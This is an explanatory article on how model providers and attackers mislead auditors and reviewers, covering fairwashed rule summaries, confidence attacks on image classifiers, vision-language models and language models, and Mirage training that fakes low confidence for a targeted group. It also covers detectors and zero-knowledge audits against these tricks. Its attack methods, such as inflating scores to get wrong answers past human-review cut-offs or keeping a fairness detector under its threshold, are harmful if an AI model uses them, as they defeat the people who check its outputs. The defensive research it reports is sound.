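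Aïvodji and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much room a provider has to cheat. The auditor fixes a level of fidelity, say 95%, and searches for the least unfair summary that reaches it. If even that summary shows most of the model's gap, the provider has little room. If it shows almost none, a fair-looking summary is poor evidence of a fair model, whether or not the provider has cheated. There was more room on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the fidelity figures. To run this search, the auditor needs only a set of people's records and the model's answers for them.

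### Looking at where the summary is wrong

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to detect the cheating. Overall fidelity counts a summary's errors regardless of whom they affect, but a summary that hides a gap between two groups has to make different errors about each.

Let $p_a$ be the share of group $a$ that the model favours. Let $T_a$ be the share of those people whom the summary also favours, and $F_a$ the share of refused people whom the summary wrongly favours. The summary then favours $p_aT_a+(1-p_a)F_a$ of the group. If $T$ and $F$ are the same for both groups, the gap in the summary is

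$$\Delta_I=(p_0-p_1)(T-F)=\Delta_B\,(T-F)$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the gap in the model's decisions.

Suppose the model favours 60% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, a gap of 0.25. A summary made with no intent to mislead, with $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$ in both groups, favours 58% and 38%, so its gap is only 0.20 and the model looks fairer than it is. By the same formula, any imperfect summary with the same $T$ and $F$ in both groups will understate an unfair model's gap. This is why Shamsabadi and colleagues say that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the model is unfair.

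A dishonest provider has to treat the groups differently to close the rest of the gap. It could leave group 0 unchanged and raise $F$ for group 1 from 0.10 to about 0.41, so that the summary favours 58% of each group. Many refused people in group 1 would then see rules under which they should have been accepted. With groups of equal size, overall fidelity would fall from 90% to 80%. An auditor might attribute that drop to an ordinary, mediocre summary, but the difference between $F$ values of 0.10 and 0.41 would be much harder to explain.

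The team's detector, FRAUD-Detect, calculates these rates for each group, along with the matching rates for unfavourable answers. It then measures how far apart the two sets are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions:

$$C_{KL}=\sum_k C_0(k)\log\frac{C_0(k)}{C_1(k)}$$

$C_0$ and $C_1$ each list the four rates for one of the two groups. In the example, the divergence is zero for the honest summary and about 0.24 for the dishonest one. The auditor treats a summary as fairwashed if its divergence exceeds a chosen threshold. The auditor needs the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the ability to run the summary, but not access to the model.

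In tests on COMPAS, Adult Income and Marketing, the divergence generally rose as the fairwashing got stronger. In one COMPAS example, halving the summary's gap quadrupled the divergence. But average divergences varied a lot between datasets. On COMPAS, summaries with only 5% fairwashing on the paper's scale averaged 0.10 to 0.17, while on Marketing even those with 50% never averaged above 0.06. For one combination of model and summary on Marketing, the average was 0.035 at 5% fairwashing and 0.034 at 50%. A threshold that suits one dataset could therefore be useless on another. To set one, an auditor would need honest summaries of similar models.

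Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested a provider who knows about the detector and keeps the divergence below its threshold. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 gave no protection, since the provider could produce a summary with no gap and escape detection. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the provider could achieve was 0.107. They count this as robustness, and the stricter threshold clearly limits the provider. But the provider can still hide half the gap, which is as much as Aïvodji and colleagues required of their rule lists in 2019. A threshold of 0.1 would also flag many of the COMPAS summaries with only 5% fairwashing, so the auditor would have to investigate many providers who had done almost nothing wrong.

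Researchers have still not settled whether differences in fidelity between groups reveal fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which is mainly about how a provider chooses among statements of what would have reversed a decision, describes large differences as a possible sign of fairwashing, but adds that some difference is inevitable whenever the summary is imperfect.

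As with the disguised classifiers, an auditor who has the decisions can ignore the explanation and calculate the gap directly, so a fairwashed summary is most dangerous to people who see only the summary.

### The bail experiment

To test how such people react, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students. All said they were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and 16 said they knew the process in depth. In the US, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. The judge should release only people who seem unlikely to flee or commit another crime.

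The data came from several US state courts and covered about 32,000 defendants released between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features, including criminal history, current charge, age, race, income and family circumstances. The students first marked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. They excluded race and gender far more often than any other feature. They most often approved earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

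The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two approved features. It predicted correctly for 83% of defendants in a test set. They made this "black box" a readable set of rules so they could show it to some students and find out whether people who understood the model would trust it.

The researchers wrote the summaries by adapting MUSE, an existing program that produces nested rules. An outer condition picks out a group of defendants, such as people charged with a felony, and inner rules predict who in that group is risky. MUSE normally looks for rules that are readable and faithful to the model. The researchers removed every candidate condition that mentioned a feature they wanted to hide, and added a reward for each approved feature that appeared. They produced three summaries with almost the same fidelity, so that differences in trust would not simply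 reflect differences in accuracy.

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw either the model or one of the summaries, chosen at random, together with its fidelity. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students then answered yes or no when asked if they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and explained why.

| What the student saw | Race and gender shown | Approved features shown | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
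|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with everything | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with approved features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four rows describe the same model. Students who saw race and gender in the summary rejected the model even when the summary also included the approved features, and most students who didn't see them accepted it. Their written reasons fit this pattern. Evidently, not many students wondered whether other features were standing in for race, despite the warning about correlations.

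Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the misleading summary made users 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, but that ratio is based on very few students. The paper doesn't give the size of each group, but the percentages fit 1 student of 11, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9, which would account for 40 of the 41. With those group sizes, if one more student shown the model itself had trusted it, the ratio would have dropped from 9.8 to 4.9.

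Although the groups were small, leaving out race and gender very probably raised trust. With 8 of 9 students trusting the model, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to almost 100%. With 1 of 11, it runs from near zero to about 41%, so the two ranges don't overlap. The difference between 70% and 88% comes down to about one student, and chance could easily have produced it, so the experiment doesn't show that adding approved features raises trust further.

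Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how judges would react. The participants were students, and nobody's liberty depended on their answer. They gave one yes-or-no answer about one model, and could not ask for its error rates or the share of Black defendants it would keep in jail. They had also recently answered a survey about which features to forbid, which may have made them look for race and little else. A court's procurement committee would probably ask more questions. But it might also trust a summary with 98% fidelity, as these students did, because fidelity is the usual measure of a summary's quality.

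### Letting the reader ask about race

The remaining six students used an interactive version of MUSE, which let them explore several summaries instead of reading a single fixed one. A judge, for instance, could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get a set of rules divided by race. Only one of the six students trusted the model.

This is encouraging, since 17% is much closer to the 9.1% for the model itself than to the 88% for the misleading summary. But with only six people, the true rate could be above 60%. The students also had a version of the program that answered honestly. A dishonest provider could remove race from the questions users can ask, just as the researchers removed it from the rules. The interactive version would be more useful to an auditor who ran it independently on the model's answers.

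### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the bail experiment with more people or with practising judges. In the closest later test, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people recruited online saw a model's predictions and judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The model was biased against women. One version used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which stood in for gender because some universities were women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted, and others saw only the prediction.

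Nobody falsified these charts, and in the second version the model did use the university, whereas the bail model's summary concealed its use of race. Readers still faced a similar problem, because the explanation named only a stand-in for gender. The chart helped participants recognise the bias when it displayed gender, but made no significant difference when it displayed the university. Some participants came to agree with the model's low rating of the women's colleges, and one wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college."

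Recognising the bias did not lead to fairer decisions. In both versions, participants who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who didn't, and about as many men. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people rationalise an unfair prediction. The law students only had to say whether they would deploy a model, and they firmly rejected the one that openly used race. They might have resisted it less if they had reviewed its recommendations one defendant at a time.

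Goyal and colleagues then told all participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges were associated with women. People who had both the charts and this information became better at recognising the bias and approved more women than before. Even so, their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who had received neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts.

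Explanations that display a sensitive feature can also make people suspicious without making them more accurate. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) compared explanations that highlighted gender with ones that highlighted features relevant to the task. According to Gallaga's University of Texas article, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gender highlighted, but those overrides were no more accurate. The paper's 2024 version reported that when the explanations looked relevant to the task, people relied on the AI in ways that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes. A summary that replaces race with features that seem legitimate may therefore lead readers to stop correcting the errors it hides.

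Some larger experiments have tested explanations written by language models. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 participants read news headlines with explanations written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Fan and colleagues ran a related study in 2026. Both studies tested whether persuasive text can make people believe a wrong answer, so they can't make up for the bail experiment's small groups.

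A reader might do better with a direct measure of bias than with a list of features. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 non-experts who made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a display of the AI's ethnic bias. With the display, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone, but only marginally less biased than with recommendations alone. The researchers had balanced the recommendations to be fair and simulated the bias figures with a random number generator, so the study shows how people respond to such a display but not whether it would help them with a biased model. A provider could also falsify the bias figure, unless someone else calculated it from the model's decisions.

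## Confidence scores pushed up or down while the answer stays the same

A reviewer with too many cases to read can set a cut-off, such as 90% confidence, and check only the cases below it. Anyone who can change the confidence scores can then decide which cases the reviewer checks.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right. A reviewer checks all 100 and has a chance to correct the 20 errors. An attacker then raises every score to 99% without changing any answers. The reviewer now checks none of the predictions, so all 20 errors go uncorrected. An accuracy test would not detect the change because accuracy is still 80%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) has risen from 0 to 0.19.

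The reviewer could guard against this by also checking a random sample of the high-confidence cases. Among these 100 predictions, a sample of 20 would include at least one error about 99% of the time. But random checks would do little against someone who alters a single case. If an insurer's model would approve an inflated claim at 80% confidence, the claimant only has to raise that one score to keep a person from reviewing the claim.

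### Four kinds of calibration attack

In their 2024 study of these attacks, Obadinma and colleagues tested four kinds, all of which keep the predicted label the same:

- An underconfidence attack lowers the score.
- An overconfidence attack raises it.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the score when the answer is right and raises it when the answer is wrong.
- A random confidence attack picks a new score at random for each case and moves the confidence towards it.

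For the first two, the attacker looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$M_{\text{under}}=p_k(\tilde{x})-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(\tilde{x})\qquad\text{or}\qquad M_{\text{over}}=1-p_k(\tilde{x})$$

where $k$ is the label the model gave the original image and $p_k$ is the probability it gives that label. The first formula shrinks the model's lead over its second choice, and the second pushes its first choice towards certainty. The other two kinds of attack combine these.

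The maximum miscalibration attack does the most damage. If the model in the example chooses between two answers, the attacker can push its 80 right answers down to about 50% confidence and its 20 wrong ones up to 99%. The reviewer then checks all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and the ECE is about 0.60. In general, the ECE can reach at most $1-q/K$, where $q$ is the model's accuracy and $K$ is the number of possible answers. Unlike underconfidence and overconfidence attacks, this attack requires knowing which answers are right, and someone who wants to mislead a hospital or an insurer often won't know.

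The main version of each attack only needs to query the model. It changes small square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the confidence moves in the intended direction and the label stays the same. Obadinma and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 rounds and changed no pixel by more than 5% of the brightness range. They attacked two standard image classifiers, ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), on 500 images from each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 contain mostly everyday objects, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs. The table gives the ECE before and after each attack.

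| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
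| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The underconfidence attack took a median of 43 to 274 queries per image, depending on the model and dataset. Raising confidence was harder than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 90%, lowering ResNet-50's confidence by 10 points took about 9 queries on average, while raising it by 10 points took about 37. For the ViT, lowering took an average of 20 queries and raising took 884.

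The overconfidence attack does little apparent harm in the table, and it reduced the ECE in four of the six tests. In all four, the model's average confidence had been below its accuracy, and in three, raising the scores brought the two closer together. An auditor who tracked only the ECE would think the model had improved in those tests. But the attack could get wrong answers past a reviewer with a 90% cut-off. It raised ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 99.6%, although about 12% of the answers were wrong. With an average that high, no more than about 4% of the scores can be below 90%, so most of the errors would pass unchecked.

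Software that looks for altered images often missed these attacks. One detector, SpectralDefense, perfectly separated ordinary attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images but did little better than chance against the overconfidence attack. It did much better on traffic signs when the attacker used the network's weights. A heat map might not help either. In the examples Obadinma and colleagues show, the Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, so a reviewer would see a normal explanation next to an altered score.

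*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the method to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their connections to other items. Even small changes to a graph often alter the predicted label, so the attacker has to search more carefully for a change that affects only the confidence.

### Defences that lower the calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues tested a wide range of defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows some results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

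| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA, which changes outputs to mislead attackers who use queries | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

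Temperature scaling, the standard correction for overconfidence, improved the scores on clean images but did not protect against the attack. Training on altered images helped somewhat but reduced accuracy. Three networks from a public ranking of attack-resistant models had an ECE of only 0.21 to 0.25 after the attack, but they started at 0.14 to 0.19 and were right less than 70% of the time.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, did best overall. It moves low scores into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate model should usually be confident. This raises the scores that the attacker had lowered on right answers, and since most answers are right, the ECE falls. But it doesn't lower the scores of wrong answers, so a reviewer who checks only low-confidence cases could still miss them.

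*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) creates images that a network classifies correctly but with low confidence, and trains the network on them. *CalCErt* (2026) aims to prove a limit on how much calibration can worsen when someone makes small changes to a medical image. Most existing guarantees cover only the predicted label, and *CalCErt* presents its method as a first step.

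### Reversing the confidence of vision-language models

Newer models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them, including InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma-3-12B. They changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 and discarded any altered image that changed even one character of the model's answer.

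They tested seven ways to measure confidence, some based on the probability of the words in the answer and others on the model's internal activity. For each, they calculated the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gives 0.5. Before the attack, the typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the question set. An attacker who knew which answers were right cut it to 0.09 or less, so wrong answers nearly always scored higher than right ones.

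An attacker without that knowledge can treat high confidence as a sign that an answer is right, then lower the high scores and raise the low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the seven measures, and the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This attack is much weaker than the other, but a reviewer who uses the scores to choose which cases to check still does worse than one who picks them at random.

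They also simulated a system that accepts confident answers automatically and sends the rest to a person. They set the confidence cut-off so that 10% of wrong answers on clean images would pass. In the worst case, the attack got the system to accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. With InternVL on one set of questions, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Accepting every answer in that test would have given 50%. In all 12 combinations of model and question set, an attack aimed directly at the system made it less accurate than accepting every answer, after the team adjusted for how often each model is normally wrong.

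The team trained confidence measures to resist the attack, but none was both useful and robust. On one set of questions, a measure for Gemma had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images to 0.629.

A separate model that checks the answers helps only when the attacker has no access to it. Across 12 pairings, the checker's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 when the attacker had no access to the checker. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker's scores and to 0.287 when the attacker had its weights. A company that uses an outside checker therefore has good reason to keep the checker's scores private.

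The attack requires the answering model's weights, so openly available models are the most exposed. The altered images did not work well on other models, and a careful viewer could see the changes in a minority of the images. Resaving the images as JPEGs at quality 50 cut the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two thirds. On long answers, some of the internal measures stayed above chance for two of the four models. The team did not attack methods that compare a model's answers to the same question asked several times.

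### Confidence that a language model states

People who use a language model through a website or an app often can't see its internal probabilities, but they can ask it for a confidence score. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether an attacker can lower the percentage the model gives. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all released before 2025. The models answered three sets of questions, one of them medical. Their confidence scores were given directly, given after step-by-step reasoning, given separately for each step, or averaged over several attempts.

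One group of attacks made small changes to the question, such as synonyms, typing errors, or swapped and missing words. The other added a sequence of words to the model's standing instructions, so that one change could affect every question. Both kept the changes that most lowered the model's stated confidence percentages.

Changing the questions lowered stated confidence modestly on average, by about 6 points when words were replaced with synonyms and by about 8 with a mixture of substitutions, swaps and deletions. These averages include many questions on which the attack failed. Where it succeeded, the typical drop was 18 points. The larger models' confidence fell by 4 to 7 points on average. Adding words to Llama-3-8B's instructions produced the biggest average drop, 29.5 points. The same method lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.8 for randomly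 chosen words.

These attacks also often changed the answer. In the test with the 29.5-point drop, Llama-3-8B changed its answer to every question it had originally got right. Confidence should fall if the new answer is wrong, so a drop like this isn't necessarily a calibration failure. Obadinma and Zhu also tried versions that targeted only confidence, and concluded that the vulnerability of confidence scores wasn't strongly related to changes in the answer. But their main results are weaker evidence of hidden tampering than those from the image attacks, which kept every answer the same. Obadinma and Zhu didn't test attacks that raise stated confidence, and expected these to have less effect because the models were already so confident.

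Telling a model to change how confident it sounds produced very large shifts in its stated confidence. A provider or intruder who can edit the model's standing instructions may therefore not need an optimised attack.

The defenses Obadinma and Zhu tested mostly failed. Rewording each prompt before the model saw it changed the model's confidence even when nobody had tampered with the prompt, and so did SmoothLLM, a method that randomly alters the prompt. In one test, rewording harmless prompts raised average confidence by about 25 points. Filters meant to catch suspicious text usually missed the prompts that had been tampered with.

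### Confidence inflated by training

A model can also overstate its confidence without any tampering, because its training rewarded it for sounding sure. If raters can't check answers and prefer the ones that sound more certain, a model trained on their preferences is rewarded for claiming 99% confidence whether or not it is right. Some scoring rules have a similar effect. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model never scores higher by admitting ignorance.

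Other rules reward honest confidence scores. One penalizes each answer by the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.16 per answer if it always states 80% confidence, and about 0.20 if it always states 99%.

Obadinma and Zhu's 2025 results fit this account. The models they tested rarely gave low confidence percentages. When they deleted words from a question, starting with the most important, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence moved by less than 15 points even after most of the question was gone. A reviewer can't learn much from a percentage that depends so little on the question. But Obadinma and Zhu didn't compare the models before and after training, so their results don't show whether raters, scoring rules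 or something else caused the high scores.

Training affects the confidence of image classifiers. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 networks trained to resist attacks with ordinary versions of the same designs. The attack-resistant networks were less overconfident, even on unaltered images.

Inflated confidence and tampered inputs need different checks. Inflation affects ordinary cases, so an auditor can find it by comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy on questions whose answers are known. This test can miss tampering, because the model's scores are accurate until someone submits an altered image.

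### How people respond to misleading confidence

Inaccurate confidence scores make people worse at deciding when to follow an AI. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify the city in each photo from three options. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to each of three groups, which saw an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups.

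| Average confidence shown | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI | Recognised that the confidence was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 28.6% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | not applicable |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 26.2% |

Shifting the confidence scores by only 10 points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit of using the AI. When the scores were too high, people followed more wrong advice, and when they were too low, people rejected more correct advice. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right, and they reported trusting the AI about as much as the people who saw accurate scores did.

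In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed them which of its practice answers were right. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their final results didn't improve significantly. People who knew the AI was overconfident followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, because they trusted both its predictions and its confidence scores less. Warning a reviewer that the scores are unreliable may therefore not be enough, and the reviewer probably also needs to know how often the AI is right.

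People who find out that confident answers were wrong may also stop trusting the system. Obadinma and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which a few such answers damaged trust that was then very difficult to rebuild. An overconfidence attack could therefore stop working sooner where people quickly learn the outcome, as they would with city photos, than where a lender or a doctor may wait months or never find out.

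None of these experiments tested people under a deliberate confidence attack. Li and colleagues set the scores themselves, as did *Adjust for Trust* (2025), whose simulated assistant was right about 70% of the time when it showed 80% confidence. The attack studies measured scores and simulated automatic cut-offs but did not show people the altered scores. A real attack could do more harm than a 10-point shift. Li and colleagues' scores were too high or too low on average, whereas a maximum miscalibration attack gives the wrong answers the highest scores, so people who paid close attention to confidence would be misled the most.

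## A lender that hides discrimination behind low confidence

A lender can avoid certain applicants without refusing them by saying that its model has low confidence in its predictions about them and sending them to a slow manual review, where extra forms and waiting lead many to give up. Rabanser and colleagues described this scenario in 2025. A regulator who counts refusals sees few in the disfavoured group, and a loan officer who handles the reviews sees a model that seems properly cautious. Both trust that the low confidence is real, but the lender has trained the model to report it. A search for tampered inputs might expose an outsider's attack, but it would find nothing here because the lender alters no applications.

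The scheme relies on abstention, a common and sensible rule under which the model withholds its decision whenever its confidence is below a threshold, and a person takes over. The lender can publish the threshold and apply it to everyone equally, yet still discriminate by controlling which applicants fall below it.

### Training a model to look unsure

Rabanser and colleagues call their training method Mirage. The lender starts with an ordinary, well-calibrated model and picks a group by any combination of features. It then continues training with a separate objective for that group:

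$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{I}(x\notin U)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x,y)+\mathbb{I}(x\in U)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot|x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon(\cdot|x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $U$ is the targeted group, $x$ is an applicant and $y$ is the correct answer. Outside the group, the model gets the usual penalty $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, which shrinks as it gives the correct answer more probability. Inside the group, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities $f$ and a target $t_\varepsilon$. The target is close to uniform but tilted towards the correct answer:

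$$t_\varepsilon(k)=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}+\varepsilon\,\mathbb{I}(k=y)$$

where $k$ is any possible answer, $C$ is the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the tilt.

With two answers (repay or default) and a tilt of 0.20, the target probability is 0.20 + 0.80/2 = 0.60 for the correct answer and 0.40 for the wrong one. If the model is 95% confident in the correct answer for someone in the group, the penalty is 0.33, and it falls to zero as confidence drops to 60%. A lender with a confidence threshold of 0.70 would then withhold the decision for every applicant at 60%, even though the model's top answer is right. The lender can still see that answer, so it keeps a good estimate of who would have repaid.

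Rabanser and colleagues also prove that a lender could create false doubt without any training, by adding neurons to a finished network. The new neurons respond only when an applicant's details fall within chosen ranges, and they add a fixed amount to the raw scores behind the probabilities. Other applicants' results don't change. If the model chooses between two answers, adding about 2.54 to the wrong answer's raw score lowers 95% confidence to 60%. But the same amount lowers 99% only to 89%, and it turns 90% confidence in the right answer into 58% confidence in the wrong one. Finer control takes more neurons, so the team used training in its experiments. Even so, the proof means auditors can't rule out false doubt by confirming that the lender ran its model correctly.

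### An accurate model that withholds its answers

One test, on a loan dataset called Credit, targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan. They made up 2.16% of the 9,000 applicants in the test data, or about 194 people. The main test used a tilt of 0.20, and the table also gives results for other tilts.

| Tilt | Target confidence | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, targeted group | ECE | Error in the targeted confidence band |
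|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Mirage | – | 91.71% | 93.61% | 0.0094 | – |
| 0 | 0.50 | 90.96% | 51.34% | 0.0138 | 0.0254 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 91.78% | 93.73% | 0.0292 | 0.1135 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 91.76% | 93.68% | 0.0201 | 0.0728 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 91.81% | 93.88% | 0.0153 | 0.0419 |

At a tilt of 0.20, accuracy hardly changed, either overall or in the targeted group. Mirage lowers the probability of the model's top answer but leaves it on top, so an accuracy test misses the drop in confidence.

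A calibration test can detect the problem. For the targeted group, the model's confidence was about 60% but its accuracy was about 94%, a gap of 0.34. The calibration error across the whole confidence band was smaller, 0.1135, presumably because the band also included applicants for whom low confidence was justified.

Results on other data were similar. On Adult Income, the team lowered confidence for married people in professional jobs, and the ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.023. The ECE of a model that estimates age from photos of faces rose from 0.067 to 0.173 when they targeted white men. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in both tests.

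### How much calibration error to accept

Since few models are perfectly calibrated, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.03, the attacked Credit model would pass. The safeguard they propose, Confidential Guardian, therefore checks each confidence band separately, so an error of 0.1135 in one band would stand out.

A more careful lender could keep the ECE lower. With a gap of 0.34, the 194 targeted applicants add only about 0.007 to the ECE, but it rose by 0.020. Most of the rise must have come from other applicants whose confidence scores the extra training also changed. A lender that added neurons instead would leave those scores alone and might end up with an ECE of only about 0.017.

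Checking each band is unreliable when the bands are small. If a band holds 100 people at 60% confidence, a well-calibrated model's accuracy will differ from 60% by more than 3 percentage points about half the time, by chance. To limit these false alarms to 5%, the auditor would need about 1,000 people in the band.

A larger tilt makes the lender harder to catch but the scheme less useful. At a tilt of 0.50, the model's confidence in its predictions for the targeted people is about 75%, so the lender needs a higher threshold and will withhold decisions from more people it wants as customers.

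With no tilt, the model's accuracy for the targeted group fell to 51%, so its confidence of about 50% was justified, and the calibration error in that band was only 0.0254. Rabanser and colleagues write that accuracy tests can easily detect this version. On Credit, however, overall accuracy fell by only 0.75 percentage points, and an auditor who had never seen the original model would have nothing to compare it with. The auditor would have to measure accuracy within the group to see the drop. A lender that never intended to lend to these people might accept worse predictions about them, and could then pass a calibration test with a model it had deliberately made useless for the group.

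Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a lender puts 100 targeted applicants, for whom the model is right 94% of the time, in the same confidence band as 300 others, for whom it is right 49% of the time. Across the whole band, the model is right 60% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. The published experiments don't include a lender that does this. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis (2025), makes the related point that calibration alone cannot fix a model that ranks its predictions in the wrong order of certainty.

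An auditor who calculated the error for the targeted group alone would still find the gap of 0.34, and 50 members of the group would be enough to show that it wasn't chance. Knowing which group to examine is harder. An auditor who compared only men with women, or Black applicants with white ones, could easily miss people under 35 with low credit scores who want to improve their homes. The auditor could start by counting which applicants most often end up in manual review. A high rate doesn't prove discrimination, since a model may have low confidence for legitimate reasons when people are rare in its training data, but the auditor can use it to decide which group's calibration to check.

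### Proving calibration without revealing the model

A lender will often refuse to give an auditor its model, which it considers a trade secret. If it sends only a list of confidence scores, it can make them up. Confidential Guardian is meant to solve both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the lender show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to him again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he would have to guess, and he would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 right answers she can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

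A lender can prove statements about its model in a similar spirit. It first makes a commitment, which works like sealing the model in an envelope: the auditor can't see inside, and the lender can't change the contents. In Confidential Guardian, the lender holds each hidden number $x$ together with a tag $M_x$, and the auditor holds two secret keys, $K_x$ and $\Delta$, such that

$$M_x=K_x+\Delta\cdot x$$

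To pass off $x+1$ as the original number, the lender would have to add $\Delta$ to the tag, but it doesn't know $\Delta$. Adding two tags gives a valid tag for the sum, because $M_x+M_y=(K_x+K_y)+\Delta(x+y)$. The two sides can therefore add hidden numbers without revealing them, which suits the calculation of calibration error, since it consists mostly of sums. To multiply hidden numbers, they have to exchange further messages.

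The audit works like this:

1. The lender commits to its model, and the auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes.
2. For each case, the lender proves that a hidden set of probabilities came from running the committed model.
3. The lender proves which confidence band the case belongs to. It adds the case to three hidden totals for that band: the number of cases, their combined confidence and the number of right answers.
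4. The lender proves whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within the agreed limit in every band.
5. The two sides reveal a single result, pass or fail.

The auditor doesn't learn the model's weights, its training data or its confidence in any one case. The auditor also doesn't learn how large the error was or in which band it occurred.

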